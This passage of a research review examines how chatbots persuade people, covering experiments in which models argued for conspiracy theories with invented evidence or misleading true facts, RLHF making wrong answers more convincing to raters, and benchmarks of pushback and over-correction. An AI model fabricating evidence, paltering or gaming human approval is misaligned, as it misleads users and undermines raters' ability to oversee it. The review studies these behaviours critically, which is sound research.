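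An increase of 8 points is still a lot for a model limited to true statements. It could choose which facts to mention and leave out the context that explained them. A chatbot arguing that NASA faked the Moon landing could say, correctly, that NASA no longer has the original data tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, without adding that recordings of the broadcast survive. Psychologists call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

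To check the accuracy of the conversations, the researchers had GPT-4 split the AI's messages into individual factual claims. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model with web search, then scored each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). For the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 26.5% of the claims supporting the theory scored below 40, compared with 11.8% of the claims against it. By this measure, most of the AI's claims were accurate even when it was free to lie. Some people also moved towards the truth partly because of false claims.

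Accuracy seems to have made surprisingly little difference to persuasion. The quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest accuracy scores raised belief by 10.7 points with the unrestricted model, 11.5 with the standard one and 5.1 with the accuracy instruction, close to the averages for all such conversations. The researchers did not randomise accuracy, so the most accurate conversations may have concerned theories with more suspicious-looking facts to draw on. Even so, a model can evidently mislead people while saying little that is false.

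The scores are less certain than they look because an AI system assigned them. Perplexity's chatbot on X often disagreed with professional fact-checkers in the sample by Renault and colleagues, although those posts were probably harder to judge than single claims. A more basic limitation is that scoring claims one at a time cannot detect paltering. The statement about NASA's tapes, for example, would get a high score. A test for misleading replies has to assess both the individual claims and the conclusion a reader would draw from the whole reply.

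An accuracy instruction is also likely to work less well against the accidental errors ordinary users encounter. GPT-4o could stop using claims it could recognise as false, but a chatbot that wrongly tells someone a photograph was taken in Yemen doesn't recognise the error, because its best information is wrong. The instruction might make it check more often or express more doubt, but the experiments did not test that.

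### Results with models from 2026

GPT-4o is an old model, but the fourth experiment repeated the comparison with newer ones. Its 1,272 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. The models had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them usually did as they were told:

| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Complied when told to argue for it | False claims when told to argue for it |
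|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the theory, and Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against it. Averaged over the three models, beliefs shifted by 20.1 points when the models argued for the theory and 20.3 points when they argued against it. The newer models also changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, although differences between the groups of participants could explain part of the increase. Claude raised belief the most and made the fewest false claims. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the evidence that people can be misled without false claims.

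When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2, unlike the other three models, complied in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined to take part in most of the rest. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A capable model can refuse to argue for falsehoods without any special instruction, but the other three show that developers can't assume it will. As with the accuracy instruction, such a refusal helps only when the model correctly identifies which side is false. GPT-5.2 called genuine news fake in Lai's tests, so a model that refuses to promote falsehoods can still deny truths.

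In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models judged the posts' content, and the researchers combined these judgments with the ratings to work out how many people would publicly support or oppose the theory. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the share who would post in support rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Gemini's effect was even smaller.

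The researchers see the finding as an advantage for truth, perhaps because people worry that sharing something false will damage their reputation. It is encouraging for limiting the spread of conspiracy theories, but less clearly so for mistaken corrections, because the AI was always right when it argued against a claim. The results would look much the same if criticism of any claim, true or false, made people reluctant to post it. Even participants whose belief did not move towards the AI's position showed the difference in sharing, which suggests that caution affects sharing more than belief does. If so, someone who receives a mistaken correction might stop sharing a true claim while still believing it. None of the participants published their posts, and nobody has tested the effect with true claims.

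### How long the changes last

In all four experiments, participants rated their belief immediately after the conversation. Those who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then talked again to an AI, which had the full text of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut the false parts. Their average belief afterwards was lower than at the start of the experiment.

That is reassuring evidence that AI-induced false beliefs can be undone, but the conditions were close to ideal. The second conversation came right after the first and addressed the specific claims that had misled people. A user who accepts a mistaken correction from an ordinary chatbot usually has no second system set up to correct those specific errors. The researchers had good ethical reasons to correct participants immediately, but as a result nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

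Evidence on how long the effects last comes only from conversations against conspiracy theories, and it is less consistent than the two-month result from 2024 suggests. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested theories about very recent events. One experiment involved 472 people within 11 days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other involved 1,042 people about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than in control groups that discussed something else with the AI, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. The conversations also reduced belief by about six points more than a list of the known facts did.

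The researchers then looked for effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first Trump experiment, a gunman was found on Trump's property. People who had discussed the earlier theory with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. But the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan (a difference of −0.5 points, 95% confidence interval −3.3 to +2.4). They did slightly lower belief in conspiracy theories in general a month later.

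The Trump experiment also shows the risk of correcting claims before the facts are known. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives at the time, so the AI used less factual argument than in conversations about older theories and put more emphasis on what was still unknown and on consulting credible sources. People still changed their minds. An AI system can therefore lower belief in a claim without having much evidence against it, which is useful if the claim is false but harmful if it turns out to be true. Chatbots also make some of their most conspicuous errors about breaking news, as when ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. In such cases, advising people to wait for more evidence is a milder error than flatly denying the claim.

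### Ratings of the AI that argued for falsehood

Participants in the GPT-4o experiments rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories more favourably than the one that debunked them. They said it made stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but it rose more among people who had talked to the AI that promoted conspiracy theories. These differences were smaller with the accuracy instruction.

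Companies often use people's ratings of replies to compare and train chatbots. On this evidence, ratings could favour a system that misleads its users. People rate how a reply seems to them, and someone persuaded by a false argument could not reliably tell that it was false. A wrong answer can therefore receive a high rating and greatly change people's beliefs.

Participants may have preferred the AI that argued for a theory more because it agreed with them than because its claims were false. It built on an idea they had brought up and found at least partly plausible, while the other AI contradicted that idea. This would be a reason to expect ratings to reward sycophancy and penalise corrections, whether right or mistaken. A company that relied on ratings might end up with a chatbot that made fewer mistaken corrections but also fewer sound ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers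 would need ratings from people whose true beliefs an AI had disputed.

The results also conflict. An analysis that pools all four experiments, leaving out conversations in which the model did not follow its instructions, found that overall ratings were instead 0.23 standard deviations higher for the AI that argued against the theory. The fourth experiment supplied less than a third of the participants, so to reverse the result of the other three, its participants would have had to prefer the debunking AI by more than three quarters of a standard deviation, a very large difference. An error in one of the two accounts seems at least as likely. Until someone resolves this, it is safer to conclude that ratings don't show which system is accurate than that people prefer the inaccurate one.

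A chatbot's style can also raise trust regardless of its accuracy. Liao and Sundar found that people were more willing to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Their study also suggests that giving users a way to verify a chatbot's claims can restore some scepticism.

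Misplaced trust in AI could make its next error more persuasive. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, by 5.4 points per standard deviation of trust with both directions combined. Frequent AI users moved 4.2 points less. These are correlations, but they suggest that trust in chatbots is distinct from experience with them, and that a product that gains users' trust without being more accurate makes them easier to mislead.

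## Factual accuracy in models tuned to persuade

Developers can make a model more persuasive through its training or its instructions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of doing this and checked the models' factual claims. Several of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

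### What the researchers varied

The three experiments had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, though some people took part more than once and the number of individuals was about 42,000. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across the experiments, the researchers used 19 models and 707 statements, and they varied four things:

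- **Scale:** the computing power used in a model's initial training, which differed more than ten-thousandfold between the smallest and largest models.
- **Post-training:** further training after that stage. One method taught models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In another, a reward model, trained to predict which replies would change people's minds, picked the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn.
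- **Prompting:** one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present plenty of facts and evidence. The basic version only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.
- **Personalisation:** whether the model had information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, age or party.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points to the average change in attitude. The instruction to present facts raised that change from 8.3 points, under the basic instruction, to 10.6.

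To check accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages, and their average accuracy scores correlated strongly with the model's (*r* = 0.84). However, all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the correlation may not hold for other models' claims.

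### Where persuasion and accuracy moved apart

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, same post-training | +1.8 points | +5.0 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

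The instruction to present facts reduced accuracy in the most persuasive models. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The reward model and the factual instruction each made models more persuasive and less accurate. Among models with the same post-training, however, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so scale is an exception to the statement in Hackenburg and colleagues' abstract that the methods that increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". The largest drop in accuracy in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o, and it is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between them.

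### Why more claims persuade

In the proposed mechanism, an instruction or reward that favours information leads the model to make more factual claims, which give participants more reasons to change their minds. When told to present facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude change.

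Accuracy falls if the additional claims are less reliable than the first few. The experiments don't show why they would be, but a model that has to produce two dozen facts about one policy may run out of well-documented ones.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The average effect would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points, the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5, and the inaccurate share from 16% to 30%. Multiplying these averages gives about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones per conversation, up from about five and one.

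The evidence for this mechanism is mostly correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to present facts may also change a model's tone or how it organises an argument. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

### Whether false claims are themselves persuasive

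A model might become more persuasive because it makes things up, or it might make more mistakes because it makes more claims. To separate these explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to present facts, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points and changed persuasiveness by −0.7 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.3).

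They regard this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. But the test was weak, because the model's rate of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. At ten claims per conversation, that is one more false claim every four conversations, which could hardly have changed many minds.

They also compared all the experimental conditions in a regression with two predictors, the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones:

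*attitude change = a + b × (all claims) + d × (inaccurate claims)*

In this equation, an additional accurate claim changes attitudes by *b* and an additional inaccurate one by *b + d*. In the third experiment, *b* was 0.31 and *d* was −0.30, so accurate claims seemed to account for nearly all of the persuasion. In the second, an accurate claim changed attitudes by an estimated 0.49 points and an inaccurate one by 0.14, though the difference could be due to chance. Conditions with many errors may also have been less persuasive for other reasons. Still, none of the experiments found evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones.

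### AI against expert persuaders

Later experiments by some of the same researchers tested the importance of volume more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed one of ten UK policies with an AI system or a person, without being told which. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the main comparisons, the AI systems changed attitudes by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

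The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect matched that of debaters who had received coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Because participants were randomly assigned to the limited or unlimited AI, this is better evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlations were. The limits changed the number of facts, the number of words and the speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

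The AI systems used fewer words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for such wording did not reduce the AI systems' lead in persuasion. These results count against the idea from the paid quiz that AI systems persuade through such words.

The researchers again used an automated system to check the claims. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Unlike in the earlier regression, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether false claims persuade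 less than true ones, but if people don't notice false claims, little keeps a persuasive model from making them.

At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A separate experiment on donations to Save the Children also found an immediate advantage for AI over canvassers, but no detectable difference about four and a half months later. These results don't show how long a mistaken correction would last, because a belief about a simple fact might last longer than an opinion about a policy, or a person might look the fact up and correct it.

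### Training a model on human approval

Few developers try to build models for political persuasion, but many train models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing without making a model more accurate.

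The experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024 on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and people with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The reading task had two versions, one using a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other using one trained on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, the two easiest tests of each program replaced human ratings during training.

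| Task | People's overall error rate | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training than before, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first version of the reading task, the models were less accurate than random guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, some faulty programs passed all the tests that people wrote to check them.

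A later examination of the code casts doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training software had cut the texts to about a tenth of their average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. Under these conditions, the model being trained had little chance of learning the right answer.

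Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full text, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for much of the improvement.

This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training on human ratings has this effect, but not a conclusive one. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, which were needed to test whether the retrained model was more convincing when wrong. A model may still be so even if it is right more often. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though they doubt that the cut-off descriptions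 explain most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They defend withholding the text from the reward model as a way to simulate people who have no time to check long documents. This is reasonable to study, since chatbot users often rate answers they can't verify, but it narrows the conclusion. The reading experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to recognise the truth, rather than what human feedback does in general.

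### Rewarding a model for accepted corrections

A developer might want to train a chatbot on how often users accept its corrections. The reward would be the same whether a correction was right or mistaken. Suppose that before training, 80 out of 100 corrections are right, and users accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the mistaken ones, or 56 in total. After training, only 75 are right, but users accept 80% of the right ones and 60% of the mistaken ones, or 75 in total. The developer would see a large improvement. Users would accept 12 more right corrections, but mistaken corrections would also lead them to give up 15 right answers instead of eight.

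The closest evidence comes from the 2025 experiments, in which a reward model picked replies for their predicted effect on people's attitudes. This lowered the accuracy of the open models' claims by only 2.2 points. But the reward model could choose only among drafts that the existing model had written, and a developer who trained the model itself could change its behaviour much more.

The effect of persuasion tuning on accuracy would depend on whether users could tell right corrections from mistaken ones. If they could, a model might earn more acceptance by checking its facts and disputing users only when it had good evidence. The retrained reading model became more accurate once the full text was available. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also did little to reduce its persuasiveness when it argued against conspiracy theories. If users couldn't tell, a model might win acceptance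 more easily with a longer, more confident argument than with a better answer.

The political experiments can't show how large the problem would be. Whether a tax should rise is partly a question of values, so participants who changed their minds had not necessarily moved towards or away from the truth. The researchers checked the claims used to support a position, whereas a mistaken correction has a false conclusion. A drop of 2 or 12 points in the accuracy of those claims therefore can't be converted into a false challenge rate.

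Wen and colleagues used tasks with right answers, but participants saw the model's advice before answering, so the study could not count how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one. To measure the effect on corrections, researchers would have to train a model on users' acceptance and then test it on people who had already answered correctly.

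## What current tests of AI pushback score

Most current tests of whether a chatbot will challenge mistaken users consist entirely of false claims or nonsensical questions. They measure how often a model objects when it should, but not how often it wrongly disputes a correct claim, so a model that disputed everything could get full marks.

### Nonsense questions with no sound ones among them

BullshitBench v2, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that combine real technical terms in a way that looks legitimate but means nothing. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense, according to Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% for the weakest models to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.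 Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 48%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the ranking is weak evidence about the current flagships.

*BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique by Ashita Orbis, covers 8,000 published responses from 80 combinations of model and reasoning setting, exactly 100 for each. That leaves no room for control questions, so none of the questions is sound.

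A model that objected to every question and always named a specific flaw could score 100% here, nine points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would also object to a nurse's sensible question about a dose, but its score would not show this. A bare refusal might also pass. Under the grading instructions that Orbis quotes, a reply scores zero if it offers the user something to act on without challenging the specific incoherence, and a refusal offers nothing to act on.

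Arena concludes from the Claude models' lead that the right training can produce models that reliably challenge broken premises. That may be true, but training that made a model more likely to object to any question, sound or not, would also raise its score. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely called genuine news fake in Lai's tests, which is some evidence against this explanation for Claude, but that was a different task. Arena also found that extended reasoning lowered the scores of most model families outside Anthropic. Without sound questions, the test can't show whether those models became worse at spotting broken premises or just less inclined to object.

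Orbis mainly objects that the grades mix up recognising nonsense with refusing to work with it. One question used an invented legal concept, "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply zero. That seems fair for a test of corrections, because the user could easily come away believing the concept is real. Orbis accepts that grading what the user sees is defensible.

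The complaint also affects few replies. Orbis used keyword searches and found explicit signs of recognition in 194 of 3,242 failed replies, or 6%, though the critique elsewhere gives the rate as 4.5%. A looser search raised the share to about 25%, but most of the extra matches were words such as "metaphor", which were more common in failed replies than in successful ones.

Orbis is too harsh on the judges. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.796 when the calculation allowed for the order of the three grades. Alpha is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. By convention, 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions and 0.8 for firm ones. The missing control questions are a much bigger problem than the grading.

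### False premises inside routine tasks

A model may correct a falsehood when it is the only thing in the message but let it pass when the user wants some work done. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 requests that each contained a false premise. One asked for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". The car reached customers in 2012, and DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date. The researchers then added that the request was for a literature review, asked for a particular format, and told the model to write only what they had outlined. DeepSeek then described the 2008 debut without objecting.

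The suppression rate is the share of premises that a model corrects when they are stated alone but accepts when they are part of a task. It ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1. But the researchers tried up to ten task wordings for each premise and counted the premise as suppressed if the model accepted it in any of them. A separate experiment, which seems to have used one full task wording per premise, gave much lower figures.

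| Model | Accepted in at least one of up to ten wordings | Accepted in the single-wording experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The first column leaves out premises that the model had failed to correct when they came alone, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Still, repetition could explain most of the gap. If a model had an independent 4% chance of accepting a premise on each try, it would have a 34% chance of accepting it at least once in ten tries, close to Claude's 31%. The single-wording figures are a better guide to what one user would see.

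The wording of the tasks also matters because many of them discouraged comments. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 17% of the premises when the prompt set only a 50-word limit, and 97% when the prompt also included an instruction to state the claim as fact without caveats. So the test partly measures whether a model obeys an instruction not to correct the user.

A model gets credit if it points out the error, steers the user to the right information, replies that it can't verify the claim, or refuses outright. A model that refused every task would therefore have a suppression rate of zero. The researchers checked by hand that every request contained at least one false claim, so the test included no cases where the user was right.

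Some items could reward a model for denying the existence of anything it hasn't heard of, a habit that can produce mistaken corrections. The researchers labelled 39 of the premises "fictional versions", such as the one in a request to compare Gemini 4.5 with GPT-6.5. A model with this habit does well on these items. Once a company releases one of the products, the same denial becomes a mistaken correction, like ChatGPT's reply that the capture of Nicolás Maduro had not happened.

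Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error internally when they go along with it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of the false claim was nearly identical with and without the task, and the words were about equally improbable under the model (*r* = 0.96). But the words were the same in both cases, so one would expect similar results whether or not the model registered that they were false. Matched true claims would have been a better comparison. The models' behaviour is stronger evidence, since they had corrected the same claims when the message contained nothing else.

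The researchers also altered Qwen3.5-9B's internal activations to make it correct false premises more often. On 134 premises it had previously let pass, its correction rate rose from 0% to 58%, while its accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark fell from 78% to 61%. The main results for this method cover only false premises, so they don't show whether the altered model had become better at acting on errors or just more likely to object.

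### Whether people notice the pushback

Pushback can also fail because the user misses it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) divides replies into phrases and labels each one as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. The test statements come from a multiple-choice exam benchmark in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asks directly whether a statement is true. In others, a student asking for search terms for an exam or a professor asking for academic papers mentions the false statement in passing.

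Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all these replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its own. The models pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend. When they pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they mostly did so only indirectly.

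The labels don't record whether the pushback was accurate. The researchers told annotators to ignore factual content that only an expert could judge and to mark only the phrases that framed the user's statement. If a user said Beijing is in Japan, a reply that "the accurate answer is actually" Korea would get the same label as one that said China. This is a sensible way to study wording across many technical subjects, but a high pushback rate could include replies that replace one error with another.

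The human study had 300 participants, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. They rated the accuracy of a statement from 1 to 5, read a model's reply, picked three useful search terms from it and rated the statement again. The search terms hid the purpose of the study and made people read as a student might. Each participant saw five replies of one randomly assigned type:

- explicit refutation without affirmation
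- indirect pushback without affirmation
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- affirmation alone

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings towards the truth. Even then, fewer than half of the ratings were correct, with English speakers rating the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. One reason may be that replies to these requests averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

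Chinese speakers responded differently. Only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed their ratings. This difference may not be cultural, because the Chinese speakers were better educated on average, they saw partly different statements, and there were only about 25 people for each type of reply. The researchers also took the replies from real model outputs instead of rewriting one reply four ways, so the types may have differed in more than their wording.

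Every statement in the human study was false, so the study supports plain wording when the model is right. But plain wording may also make mistaken corrections harder to ignore, and the indirect phrasing that made readers miss good corrections might help them by making them miss bad ones too. Testing this would require showing people explicit and indirect refutations of true statements.

The exam benchmark could easily measure pushback against true statements, because each question yields one true statement and three false ones. The researchers came closest to doing this when they made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". That opening increased pushback against false statements, in some cases to the level models reached when asked directly whether the statement was true. *Pushback in a Haystack* acknowledges that some of the increase came with false positives, which its main results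 leave out.

### Tests with users who are right

Two tests include far more users who are right than *Playing Devil's Advocate*, which had only eight true claims.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether methods that reduce sycophancy also make models reject correct information. The researchers took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly, added a message from a user who tentatively offered the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it. The table shows these acceptance rates for Qwen2.5-7B, beside its accuracy when the user had introduced an error. SMART, the researchers' own method, trains the model on its reasoning steps, and GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

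| Method | Right when the user was wrong | Accepted the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Either column alone would be misleading. A model that agreed with everyone would score 100% in the second column, and the step-by-step instruction looks good there mainly because the model tended to go along with users. Training on examples of disagreement made the model somewhat better at resisting errors, but the three models in the study rejected between 53% and 73% of right answers after this training.

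Beigi and colleagues take this as confirmation that training a model to be sceptical can make it reject the truth. The result is suggestive, but they give no acceptance rates for the unmodified models, so the effect of the training is unclear. They also tested only questions that the model had got wrong by itself, where it is most likely to dispute a user who is right, so the rates are too high to use as general false challenge rates. The models are also small and old.

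The larger study, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes-or-no questions derived from real Chinese searches. The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". In one version of each prompt the user stated the right answer, and in another the wrong one. The researchers then repeated both versions with an instruction not to go along with the user's view unless it was true.

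The table shows how the models replied before and after the instruction. The column for disputing a right user gives the false challenge rate.

| Model | Agreed with a wrong user | Disputed a right user | Confirmed a right user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 26.8% → 26.0% | 21.2% → 23.8% | 57.0% → 55.9% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 41.4% → 33.5% | 25.7% → 31.3% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 22.1% → 15.8% | 22.6% → 16.3% | 48.1% → 44.8% |
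| DeepSeek, reasoning | 26.9% → 22.8% | 18.5% → 17.4% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao, no reasoning | 21.6% → 12.3% | 15.5% → 10.2% | 52.7% → 42.5% |
| Doubao, reasoning | 31.1% → 31.5% | 21.8% → 20.1% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

With reasoning on, Qwen agreed with mistaken users 7.9 points less often after the instruction, but it disputed correct users 5.6 points more often. A test that included only mistaken users would have shown only the improvement. DeepSeek and Doubao disputed correct users less often because they answered "Uncertain" more often. In all six settings, the models confirmed fewer correct answers.

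The instruction's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often users are right. If users are right half the time, the instruction raises the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point for Qwen and lowers it by 1.7 to 7.3 points in the other four settings. A model can avoid agreeing with a wrong user and still not give the right answer. When users were wrong, Doubao without reasoning agreed with them much less after the instruction, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 42.1% to 37.8%, and half of its replies were now "Uncertain".

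The warning about accommodating users may not be the only cause of that uncertainty. The same prompt also explained when to answer "Uncertain", which the earlier prompts did not. Because Liu and colleagues changed both at once, the explanation may have had more effect than the warning.

Most of the mistaken corrections probably came from gaps in the models' knowledge rather than a tendency to contradict users. When the user gave no opinion, the models were already wrong on 12.5% to 29.3% of the questions, and these rates changed by less than four percentage points in either direction when the user stated the right answer. The models could not search the web, so a deployed chatbot with search could have a much lower false challenge rate. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, which an AI-assisted process produced.

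### What a model that disputed everything would score

The table applies each test to an imaginary model that always disputes the user. When the user gives a yes-or-no answer, the model gives the opposite one.

| Test | What earns credit | Users who are right | Result for the always-disputing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BullshitBench v2 (Arena) | Clear pushback | None | Up to 100% |
| *Knowing but Not Correcting* | Correcting or refusing during a task | None | No suppression, the best possible result |
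| *Pushback in a Haystack* | Phrases that dispute the statement | Not in the main results | 100% pushback |
| Check for over-correction (Beigi and colleagues) | Accepting the user's right answer | All | 0% |
| Chinese yes-or-no questions (Liu and colleagues) | Giving the right answer | Half | 100% with wrong users, 0% with right ones |

Developers' own tests can have the same weakness. Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, includes a score for "encouragement of user delusion". Orbis describes it as a test of whether models validate delusional beliefs instead of correcting them. A model that contradicted every user would do well on that score, so the score needs a companion test in which the user's unusual belief is true.

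Including users who are right does not solve the problem if the test reports only accuracy. On the Chinese questions, the always-disputing model would be right half the time. It would rank above DeepSeek and Doubao, which averaged 47.8% and 47.4% without reasoning and before the instruction. They scored lower because they often answered "Uncertain", which counts the same as a wrong answer. But DeepSeek gave a wrong answer only 22% of the time and Doubao 19%, compared with 50% for the always-disputing model. A joint score for correctness and persuasiveness would have to count wrong and uncertain answers separately.

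## How to score correctness and persuasiveness together

One way to combine correctness and persuasiveness in a single score is to count how many right beliefs users gain and lose.

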